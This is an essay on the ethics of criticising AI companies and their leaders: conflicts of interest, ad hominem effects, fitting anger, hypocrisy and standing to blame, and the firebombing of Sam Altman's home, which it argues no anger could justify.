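In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it and asked whether Musk was funding them. One was Encode, which had campaigned for California's SB 53 and filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Encode denied that he was behind it. If he had been, people would have had reason to doubt anything Encode said about OpenAI that they couldn't check, but its reasons for supporting SB 53 would have been just as good. The same goes for campaigns on the other side. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors.

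Hidden funding is worse than open funding. *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, a review of research on the drinks industry, describes how the Portman Group, an alcohol industry body, offered five academics large fees to write anonymous critiques of a major World Health Organization summary of the evidence on alcohol policy. Readers could still have examined the critics' arguments. But the critiques would also have looked like testimony from five independent experts who had each found the summary weak, when the same industry body had paid them all.

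Open links between AI critics and their funders, such as those Parker Thayer traced after Coxon's resignation, are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. People who think AI may kill everyone have an obvious reason to pay for campaigns about it, so such links would exist whether or not the danger is real. People who think the danger is imaginary rarely care enough to spend months arguing about it, so the sceptics who do are often angry at the other side or have something to gain. The sceptics' anger and the campaigners' funding therefore don't show that either side is wrong.

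### How much an alleged conflict of interest lowers belief

Readers respond to attacks on motive. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) showed 12 scientific claims to 439 American students, and then to 199 adults from across the country. The claims were invented or unfamiliar, so that participants wouldn't already have firm opinions about them. In one, a Dr Martinez says that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers.

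Each participant read six of the claims alone and six with an extra sentence attacking the study or the scientist. They might read, for example, that Martinez's study had no control group, or that he had been a paid consultant to the powder's manufacturer for over eight years. Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale from “strongly favor” to “strongly oppose”. Barnes and colleagues told them to judge whether the claim was true rather than judge the researcher, then compared each rating with the average for the same claim without an attack.

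| What the extra sentence alleged | Average fall, students | Average fall, adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's university had low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Other researchers thought the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

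In both groups, the first four attacks reduced belief by amounts that the researchers could not reliably tell apart. The last two had no reliable effect.

Participants could not look at the research, so they had to treat each claim as testimony, and they reasonably trusted a paid consultant less. Trusting him as little as a scientist whose study had a serious flaw is harder to justify, because a consultant may run an excellent study, while a study with no control group can't show that the powder did anything. The review of drug trials suggests that participants should have discounted his claim less, since sponsored studies were only somewhat more likely than others to find that a product worked. Sloppiness also mattered oddly little to participants, given that testimony depends on competence as well as honesty, though perhaps they dismissed it as gossip.

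Barnes and colleagues say they studied what influences people, not what should. They note that 91% of anti-vaccine websites claim medical research is full of conflicts of interest, so people with bad arguments can allege such conflicts as easily as people with good ones. A critic who mentions an AI executive's shares, even as background, should expect it to damage the executive's credibility about as much as a demonstrated error would.

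### Whether criticism of motives misses the point

Some people object that attacks on motive, even when relevant, are aimed at the wrong target. Amodei made a similar objection in August 2026, in an exchange with investor Gavin Baker. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic “might be the only private company in the world at some point”. Kahn reports that an Anthropic executive called this “complete and utter nonsense”.

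Baker then thanked one of Amodei's defenders for setting the record straight. But he said the larger issue was that serious people in Silicon Valley had believed the story because it fitted Amodei's public messaging. This argument makes the charge almost impossible to answer. If a story about someone is false, it is no further evidence against him that people who distrust him find it plausible. Sacks pointed out, correctly, that Amodei had not denied the story himself, but Amodei's company had plainly denied it.

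Baker also complained that Amodei's warnings had helped turn Americans against AI and data centres. According to The Indian Express, he wanted Amodei to be “a more positive advocate for his own industry”. Amodei replied that he talked about benefits as much as risks, and that the public had distrusted companies and governments for decades. He wrote that most people now find it deceptive to say AI will cure cancer, and that what would work is “actually curing cancer”. In a passage quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2026), Amodei called the failure to deliver such benefits “by far the most accurate criticism” of AI companies, and said critics should make it instead of “all this stuff about messaging and marketing”.

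He was defending his message rather than his motives. But if he is right, most of the talk about advertising and regulatory capture is misdirected too.

His view has a lot of merit. Anyone can check whether patients have a new treatment, and the treatment will help them whatever its makers wanted. His criticism also applies to every developer, including those that never warn about anything. Fidji Simo, an adviser to OpenAI who says she disagrees with Amodei on most things, agreed that real cures would persuade people better than promises. She added that smarter models can't produce cures until someone builds the missing infrastructure and collects the data, so slow progress may not be wholly the developers' fault.

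But AI companies can answer criticism about undelivered benefits by building better AI. Someone who fears the technology has a different complaint, which Amodei's view leaves out. That omission is a reason to criticize his view, but dismissing it because it suits him would be Bulverism. If Anthropic's models helped to cure a common cancer in 2028, patients would be right to be grateful. The public would still need to know whether the company would withdraw a very profitable model that had begun to look dangerous, and the cure would be little evidence of that.

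If Anthropic's leaders alone decide on the withdrawal, it matters what they care about most when safety is expensive, because nobody outside the company can enforce its assurances about pausing or delaying its models. Their motives would matter less if a regulator could order the withdrawal, since the public would then mainly need to know whether the regulator was competent and independent. Amodei has admitted that Anthropic is “under an incredible amount of commercial pressure”, according to Fortune (2025), although he denies that its safety work is theatre. It is therefore relevant to ask how he will respond to that pressure.

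Public statements also matter more than Amodei's reply to Baker suggests. In September he said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that "for too long the industry lied" to people about whether AI had risks. This was a serious criticism of messaging, because people outside the companies have to rely on what developers tell them. He ought to say who lied and when. He didn't contradict himself, because he had called the criticism about benefits the most accurate one, not the only one. But his accusation shows why people care whether a developer is honest as well as whether it has cured any diseases.

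### A check before publishing

Before publishing a sentence about someone's motives, a critic can ask herself four questions.

1. Which claim does this sentence answer? If it answers none, it is a remark about the person, and she should present it as one.
2. Can readers check the reasons for that claim themselves? If they can, she should deal with the reasons. If they have to take the speaker's word, she can mention his interest and say what they are taking on trust.
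3. Does she know his motive, or only his incentive? If she knows only that he stands to gain, she should write that, and delete “conveniently”.
4. Would she write the same about someone on her own side who had as much to gain?

Praise for a developer's motives should meet the same standard of evidence as criticism. Otherwise, the public could end up thinking too well of AI companies. "Altman delayed the listing because he cares about safety" is a claim about motive, and it needs as much evidence as a criticism of his motives.

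Suppose a writer responds to Amodei's case for AI rules with, “Amodei wants AI rules because they will crush his competitors.” His case is public, so she could assess it directly, and all she knows about his motive is that Anthropic might benefit. She could instead write, “The rules Amodei wants would cost new companies more than they cost Anthropic.” She would then have to check how the rules apply to new companies, and she might drop the claim after reading the exemptions.

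## Whether anger at AI companies and their leaders is justified

Suppose a developer called Cedar releases a model with five weeks of testing left to do, and three patients then die. The daughter of one of them is furious with the company. Her lawyer warns that angry letters will make Cedar less willing to settle. Her brother points out that she works for another developer that skips tests, and that she has never complained about it. One night she thinks of throwing a brick through a window of the chief executive's house.

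Whether her anger is justified depends on several separate questions. Her anger is *fitting* if Cedar did the kind of wrong she is angry about. It may or may not be useful, and she may or may not have *standing*, meaning that she is entitled to blame Cedar. The lawyer's warning is about usefulness and the brother's remark is about standing, so neither shows whether Cedar wronged her family. Even if Cedar did, and she has standing to blame it, there are limits to what she may do because she is angry, and the brick would exceed them.

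### Fitting anger and useful anger

An emotion can be appropriate because it is morally good to feel or because it represents its object accurately. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warn against confusing the two. Envy is unattractive, but it is accurate if your rival has something good that you lack. The philosopher Yao thinks this distinction applies less widely than D'Arms and Jacobson claim. But it still shows the mistake in telling the daughter that, because her anger will cost her money, Cedar did nothing to deserve it.

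In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), Amia Srinivasan applies a similar distinction to politics. She begins with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union between James Baldwin and William F. Buckley. Baldwin said that black Americans had built the country's economy for nothing, under the whip. Buckley, a conservative editor, replied that the situation was “dastardly” but that bitterness would only hurt black people. Srinivasan grants, for the sake of argument, that anger generally makes things worse, but she still thinks Buckley's reply changes the subject. If an unfaithful lover tells you not to be angry because it will only make him cheat more, he may be right, but he has also given you a second reason to be angry.

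Srinivasan does not fully define fitting anger, but she sets some conditions. There must be a real moral violation, and the angry person must know about it, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it. Someone who had hated all technology companies for years before learning of Cedar's skipped tests may not be angry because of them. Tamara Fakhoury's *Oppositional Anger* (2021) rejects the requirement that a person's reason for anger match the fact that justifies it. If a newspaper had wrongly reported that Cedar skipped its tests, Srinivasan would say that the daughter's anger was excusable but not fitting.

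Srinivasan compares fitting anger to the appreciation of beauty. Someone could have all the right moral beliefs and do everything she ought to, yet feel nothing when she sees injustice. Srinivasan doesn't accuse this person of doing wrong, but thinks something is missing in her. A sceptic can reply that only actions matter. But even someone who accepts only part of Srinivasan's argument has a reason not to assume that an angry critic has stopped thinking.

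People who are wronged often have to choose between feeling fitting anger and improving their situation. Srinivasan calls this *affective injustice* and regards it as a further wrong. A junior engineer who thinks a launch is reckless, but whose visa depends on keeping quiet, is in something like this position, unlike a columnist whose readers enjoy attacks on billionaires.

In a later interview, Srinivasan and Law's *The Aptness of Anger* (2025), Srinivasan says that people who call a protest counterproductive often mean that it makes them uncomfortable. She also stresses that a great deal of anger is unfitting or aimed at the wrong people, as when voters who are right to be angry about economic hardship blame migrants for it. An illustrator whose work an AI company used without permission could make a similar mistake by getting angry at a colleague who uses ChatGPT to write emails.

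Public anger can't prove that a developer did wrong. As Chris Bertram (2019) points out in *Haters gonna hate*, we need an independent account of what is wrong before we can decide whether anger is fitting. For AI developers, that account has to be based on what they did, what they had promised and what risks they took.

### Why carelessness is enough

Anger at AI leaders can be fair even if they aren't greedy or malicious, although angry people often look for these motives as if they were required. P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) explains why they aren't. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it on purpose. But you will resent it much more if he did it out of malice, or “in contemptuous disregard” of your existence. Strawson thinks we care a great deal about the attitudes other people's actions show towards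 us. We demand some goodwill or regard, and resent its absence.

Pamela Hieronymi's book *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* connects Strawson's example with Justice Holmes's remark that even a dog knows the difference between being kicked and being stumbled over. But a company can also harm people because it never checked whether it would, and critics usually accuse AI developers of something closer to this. Cedar's chief executive may have wished the patients well and still have given their safety almost no thought, and that indifference is a good reason for anger, whatever made her hurry.

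Recklessness can deserve anger in the same way. A leader who sincerely fears a disaster, yet accepts a large chance of one on everyone's behalf, may care deeply about the people at risk. But her fear doesn't show that she gave their interests enough weight when she decided, and they can reasonably ask how her concern affected what she did.

People other than the victims can be angry too. In the Open University's summary, Strawson distinguishes resentment at how people treat us from indignation at how they treat others. The daughter's neighbours may be indignant about Cedar even if no model has handled their records. The daughter herself may well feel both, since Cedar killed her father and treated her family's loss as an acceptable risk.

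### Excuses that remove anger and excuses that reduce it

Strawson divides the considerations that soften resentment into two groups. The first includes pleas such as “He didn't know” and “They left him no alternative”. If we accept one of these, we still see the person as a responsible adult, but we think he was only partly responsible for this injury, or not responsible at all. The second group gives us reason to see the person himself differently, either temporarily, because he was under great strain, or for longer, because he is a small child or seriously ill.

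Ignorance removes the reason for anger at a developer who could not have been expected to know. If a convincing forged test report had deceived Cedar's chief executive, the daughter should be angry with the forger. If the chief executive could easily have checked, her ignorance only reduces the reason for anger, because she still showed some disregard for patients, though less than someone who knew about the missing tests. If she avoided the test results so that she could later say she hadn't seen them, her ignorance is no excuse, and avoiding them makes her conduct worse.

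Similarly, the excuse that a company had no alternative makes anger unjustified if every other option was at least as dangerous, for example if Cedar had to release an untested repair because criminals were already shutting down hospitals. Competitive pressure rarely leaves a company so little choice. When it means that the careful option would badly hurt the company, anger may be less justified, but not entirely unjustified.

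Strain belongs to Strawson's second group. He says that when someone "wasn't himself", we resent him less for what he did, or not at all. A chief executive who made one bad decision after three nights without sleep may deserve some of this leniency. But a company that always makes decisions this way can't use exhaustion as an excuse, because it set the schedule. Benjamin De Mesel writes in *P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility* that the later Strawson said directly that responsibility requires knowledge and the ability to do otherwise. An assessor therefore does well to start with those two conditions.

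Strawson also describes how anger can end. To ask for forgiveness is partly to admit that one's attitude deserved resentment, and partly to renounce that attitude. If Cedar said that it regretted “any distress” but changed nothing, the daughter would have no reason to forgive it. She would have good reason to be less angry if Cedar admitted what it did, paid the families and gave outsiders the power to delay its next launch, though nobody could demand that she forgive it.

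### The case against anger

Some philosophers think anger is a mistake even when someone has done wrong. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016) that ordinary anger includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer in return. In her view, this wish makes sense only if the suffering would repair the damage, which it won't, or if the victim mainly wants to lower the wrongdoer's status relative to her own. Making the wrongdoer suffer can achieve the second aim, but Nussbaum thinks that aim puts far too much value on status. She makes an exception for *transition-anger*, in which a person thinks something is outrageous and turns at once to preventing it from happening again.

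Some anger at AI leaders includes a wish for payback or status. Humiliating Sam Altman in court wouldn't make a model safer, though people might enjoy seeing it. Critics could ask themselves whether they would be satisfied if a company admitted its fault, compensated its victims and changed its rules, while its chief executive stayed rich and popular. If not, they may partly want payback or status, though they may also think a penalty would deter others.

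Srinivasan replies that angry people often want something else. If a friend betrays you, you may want her to recognise what she did to you. Recognising it may hurt her, but you wouldn't be satisfied if she broke her leg instead. The daughter may want the same recognition from Cedar's chief executive. Josie Roux (2025), in *Calm Down, You'll Make It Worse*, argues that Nussbaum's advice to move quickly to transition-anger is itself an affective injustice, because it asks victims to give up a fitting response for the sake of better consequences. *Political Rage and the Value of Valuing* (2023) also answers the critics of anger with the simple thought that some people have "every right" to be angry.

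Glen Pettigrove raises a different problem, which seems to me more serious for anyone judging a developer. He draws on psychological studies in which anger distorted people's judgement even about matters unrelated to its cause. In one experiment, Jennifer Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock (1998) showed some participants a film of a bully beating a boy, then asked them about unrelated accidents in which someone had been careless. Anger from the film made people more punitive towards the careless defendants. The effect was weaker among participants who expected to have to explain their judgements.

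A critic who is angry with Meta about children's safety may therefore judge its next model too harshly. Srinivasan accepts this possibility, but says that anger can also help people notice injustice, and that whether it does our knowledge more harm than good is largely an open empirical question. Paytas (2022) similarly notes that anger can help people communicate how serious a harm was or rouse them to defend the vulnerable, but can also overwhelm them and impair their decisions. Given the experiment, one precaution is to write down the evidence for each charge and show it to someone who doesn't share the anger.

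Myisha Cherry's *Political Anger* (2022) suggests that these debates would improve if people distinguished between kinds of anger and noticed the burdens they impose by telling others to calm down. Her book *The Case for Rage* (2021) defends a kind she names after the poet Audre Lorde. It is directed at racial injustice, aims at change and includes concern for other people's freedom as well as one's own. Cherry contrasts it with other kinds, such as rage that lashes out at everyone. Her distinction makes Nussbaum's objection look too general, although people are probably not very good at telling which kind of anger they have.

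### Whether to call people evil

In an online discussion among people worried about AI, one participant argued that they should publicly condemn the people who build it as well as the technology. The participant proposed calling AI companies' leaders, staff and investors evil, ostracising them, and later offering a way back to any who exposed what their employers were doing. Part of the argument was that parents denounce anyone who threatens their children, so nobody will believe campaigners who say the industry may kill everyone's children but stay friendly with the people responsible. The participant suspected that many campaigners went easy on AI researchers because the researchers were their friends, neighbours or housemates.

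Others replied that someone who does evil things isn't necessarily evil. One was willing to call the work evil and the behaviour of people who ignored expert warnings disgusting, but thought that calling a person evil would make it harder for them to change their mind gradually. Another pointed out that many people who make terrible choices in one situation would behave decently in others. This participant also worried about being wrong, because a quick apology can't undo the damage of getting someone ostracised. The original participant answered that ten years of polite conversation had achieved nothing, and that people were ignoring their own doubts because of large salaries.

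A researcher working on alignment at OpenAI said that he did the job because he took the danger very seriously, and that the proposed tactic would only make him less willing to talk to people who used it. He objected strongly to a comparison with Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Another participant thought the comparison was poor and instead suggested Thomas Midgley, who insisted that leaded petrol was safe despite evidence that it wasn't.

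The demand for consistency is partly right. Someone who thinks a company is recklessly endangering everybody should be willing to blame the people responsible, even when doing so is socially awkward. But people can be blamed severely without being called evil. A reckless launch shows how much regard the company's leaders had for others on that occasion. Calling a leader evil is a claim about her whole character, which requires evidence from other parts of her life. The proposal also covers safety staff, on the grounds that their work is public relations. A researcher who joined OpenAI to reduce the danger may be badly mistaken about what he can achieve there, but he hasn't shown indifference to whether people die.

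The two sides also disagreed about whether stigma works. The original participant thought shame would drive people out of the industry, while the OpenAI researcher thought radicals usually delay the causes they support. Neither gave much evidence about AI workers. Even if stigma did work, that wouldn't show that the people accused are evil, just as anger being useless wouldn't show that it is unfitting.

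### Turning AI into a moral issue

The psychologist Michael Inzlicht worries that AI has become too much of a moral issue. In his introduction to *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), a guest essay by his student Oldemburgo de Mello, he says that discussions of AI have become “fever-pitched” and that some people refuse to examine their opinions. Inzlicht thinks people should moralise as little as possible, and that when they do, they should be willing to change their minds in response to evidence. He gives the condemnation of homosexuality as an example of a moral conviction that did harm because it wasn't open to refutation.

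*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and others, reports four studies. The first examined almost 70,000 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that moral language was about as common in those about AI as in those about vaccines and genetically modified food. The researchers then asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed a given use outright, and most of them said the consequences would not change their view. People who moralised one use tended to moralise the others, as though they had a single attitude towards AI, and they often gave practical reasons for it.

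In the last study, the researchers went back to participants 75 and 573 days later and gave them a task in which using AI would help. Someone whose earlier moralisation score was one standard deviation higher (a common measure of how far people differ from the average) used AI 42% less. This is good evidence that people acted on their attitudes, but it doesn't show that the attitudes were unreasonable. An artist who objects that a company trained its model on her paintings without permission needn't change her mind when she learns how many people enjoy the results, because her complaint was that the company didn't have her permission.

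The single attitude is more worrying, because it suggests that some opponents decide they are against AI before they look for objections. If a person moves from water use to errors to the loss of craft as each objection is answered, it's doubtful whether she is angry about any of them, though her objections might still be correct. The study asked about uses of AI, such as art and romantic companions, rather than AI companies, so it doesn't measure anger at Altman or Amodei.

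Oldemburgo de Mello is less opposed to moralising than Inzlicht is. She says she doesn't want people to stop seeing AI as a moral issue. She wants AI's critics to stay in the conversation and get their facts right, partly because the companies have lobbyists and can easily dismiss a complaint that contains a mistake. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), she accepts that refusing to weigh benefits against a moral principle could be reasonable, and asks whether it is reasonable for AI. One reader of her first essay objected that getting companies to put responsibility before profit may be much harder than getting critics to listen. The objection seems fair, and her studies didn't test it.

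### What the public thinks

Pollsters rarely ask the public about anger. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned, and 10% were more excited. The question doesn't mention any company or wrongdoing. People can be concerned about an earthquake without blaming anybody for it, so the answers don't show whether respondents blame AI developers. Wanting AI development to slow down, as most Americans do, doesn't imply blame either, since someone may just need time to retrain.

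Joe Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI All the Time*, complains that executives treat public hostility as a trust problem that better messages could solve. He cites a 6,500-word essay in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it was "surprising" how much of what AI developers say is full of doom. Wilkins exaggerates when he writes as if AI were making everybody's life worse, since many people use it happily. But his complaint resembles Srinivasan's about Buckley. A company that asks only what causes the anger and how to reduce it avoids asking whether people have a good reason to be angry.

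Critics can make the same mistake about the companies' supporters. If a patient says she is grateful for an AI system that found her tumour, critics don't answer her by saying that advertising has influenced her.

### Who is entitled to blame

The daughter's brother thinks she has no right to complain about Cedar while she works for a company that does the same. R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that a hypocrite treats his own interest in escaping blame as more important than other people's, and so denies that they are his moral equals. In *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018), Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller argue that hypocrites lose the right to blame others for breaking a rule if they are inclined, without good reason, to excuse themselves for breaking the same rule.

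On this view, people don't lose standing to blame others just because they have broken the same rule themselves. If the daughter realized that her own employer was as careless as Cedar, and blamed herself for keeping quiet about it, she could blame Cedar too. Macalester Bell doubts that hypocrisy removes standing at all, because a hypocrite's blame can still draw attention to a real wrong.

Rivals often have the weakest standing to criticize an AI company. If Musk condemned OpenAI for racing to build dangerous AI while xAI did the same, he would need to explain why the rule applied only to OpenAI. On Fritz and Miller's account, he would lose standing only for that complaint. His accusation that OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose rests on a different rule, so his conduct at xAI wouldn't disqualify him from making it. The same test applies to Amodei, who said the industry had lied about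 risks. He has standing to say so only if he is prepared to include any lies Anthropic told.

Paying users contribute to what they criticise, but usually very little, and they may also be harmed by it. Families have sued companies including OpenAI and Google over claims that their chatbots contributed to a relative's death, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home*. A mother whose son had died would be as entitled as anyone to blame the company, even if she had paid for his subscription. A user who wants stricter safeguards for everyone else but regularly gets round them himself has less standing to do so.

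Investors vary in the same way. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at the listing and would sell them if a launch slipped by a month has little right to blame Amodei for hurrying, but someone whose pension fund bought the shares automatically can fairly do so.

Among critics of AI companies, former employees have usually contributed most to the work they criticise, and often know most about it. Coxon, for example, helped to train the models he now warns about. If he accepts his share of the blame, his past doesn't take away his right to criticise. He left before his shares vested, which suggests that he wasn't exempting himself. Letting only outsiders blame the industry would silence many of the people who saw what happened. It seems better to expect critics to admit their own part first.

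Developers might also reply that their decisions are none of the public's business. That is a good reply to many complaints, such as those about how a chief executive spends his weekends, but not to complaints about decisions that put other people at risk.

### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Altman wrote that it bounced off and that nobody was hurt. The police arrested a 20-year-old man, whom they also suspected of threatening OpenAI's headquarters later that morning. They booked him on suspicion of attempted murder, arson, making criminal threats and other offences. The police didn't comment publicly on a motive. The San Francisco Chronicle reported on a blog that appeared to be the man's, with posts about existential risk from AI, but the police would not confirm that it was his.

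Hours later Altman published a post with a photograph of his husband and child, which he hoped might discourage another attack. He said that anxiety about AI was justified and admitted to some mistakes, including his handling of the conflict with OpenAI's former board. He called on people to “de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics”. He also wrote that he had underestimated the power of words, and mentioned an “incendiary article” about him from a few days earlier. He didn't name the article, but he evidently meant the New Yorker's long profile, published that Monday, which had questioned his honesty.

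Mother Jones (2026) correctly objected that Altman had no evidence for the link he implied. Nothing the police had said by then suggested that the suspect had read the profile, and a man worried about human extinction might not have cared whether Altman told his colleagues the truth. An editor at the newsletter Transformer made a similar objection, and Altman replied that he regretted some of his wording.

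The objection is serious because linking the attack to the profile could make readers feel that repeating its allegations was dangerous or indecent. The attack didn't change whether those allegations were true. Even if the attacker had read the profile, that wouldn't show that the journalists did wrong. They would be at fault if they had encouraged violence or been careless with facts that made Altman look like a target, but an accurate report about a powerful man's honesty isn't wrong just because someone violent may read it.

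But Altman's critics should be fair to him as well. Mother Jones says his use of the word "tactics" shows that he thinks such reporting is deliberately dishonest and leads to violence. A more natural reading is that he meant firebombs, since his house had just been firebombed. Mother Jones also says that if he really wants to calm things down, he must answer for OpenAI's military contract and energy use. He may well have to answer for those, but people should be able to ask not to have their homes set on fire without settling every other complaint first.

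Altman said he was angry, and he had good reason to be angry with whoever threw the bottle. His anger at the journalists would be justified only if they had treated him unfairly, and the attack doesn't show whether they had. The attack is also no reason to think that warnings about AI are false, or that the people who give them are dangerous, since most of them have never threatened anyone.

### Why fitting anger does not permit violence

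Calling anger fitting implies that someone did wrong, but not that the angry person may hurt them. Srinivasan makes this point at the end of her defence of anger. She rejects the argument that people should not be angry because anger has bad consequences. But she says that when violence is wrong, it is presumably wrong because it breaks a moral prohibition, whatever its consequences. Anyone who could not be angry without becoming violent would therefore have to give up the anger.

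Someone could try to justify an attack on AI executives without appealing to anger. They could argue that the executives are about to kill everyone, so using force against them is defence of others, just as most people think we may use force to stop a murderer. Anyone who takes estimates like Hubinger's seriously should have an answer to this argument.

Defensive force has to be necessary and likely to work, and it must not endanger innocent people out of proportion to what it protects. Firebombing Altman's house meets none of these conditions. It is unnecessary because people who want to stop AI development can still vote, sue, strike, publish and campaign, as many are doing with some success. It would very probably achieve nothing, because OpenAI has other executives and other companies are building similar models, though being replaceable is a poor excuse for developers' own conduct. It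 would also endanger Altman's husband and child, who have made no decisions about AI.

The unilateralist's curse applies to violence as well as to founding AI companies, since people who act alone tend to be those who have overestimated the danger or the good that force would do. Campaigners complain, with reason, that a few executives are gambling with everybody's lives without asking, but a person who decides alone that somebody must die for the good of humanity is also gambling with other people's lives without asking them.

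Threats are wrong for related reasons. A person who threatens to burn down an office tries to control the people inside through fear and gives them no reason to think he is right. The threat wrongs all of them, including receptionists and the researchers most likely to object to a reckless launch, even if it achieves its aim.

The daughter may not throw her brick either, although a window matters far less than a life. She can't know who is behind the window, and the brick is meant to frighten someone at home. She may stand outside Cedar's offices with her father's photograph, tell reporters exactly what the company did, and refuse a settlement that would require her to keep quiet. Her lawyer may be right that this will cost her money, but she is entitled to decide it is worth it.
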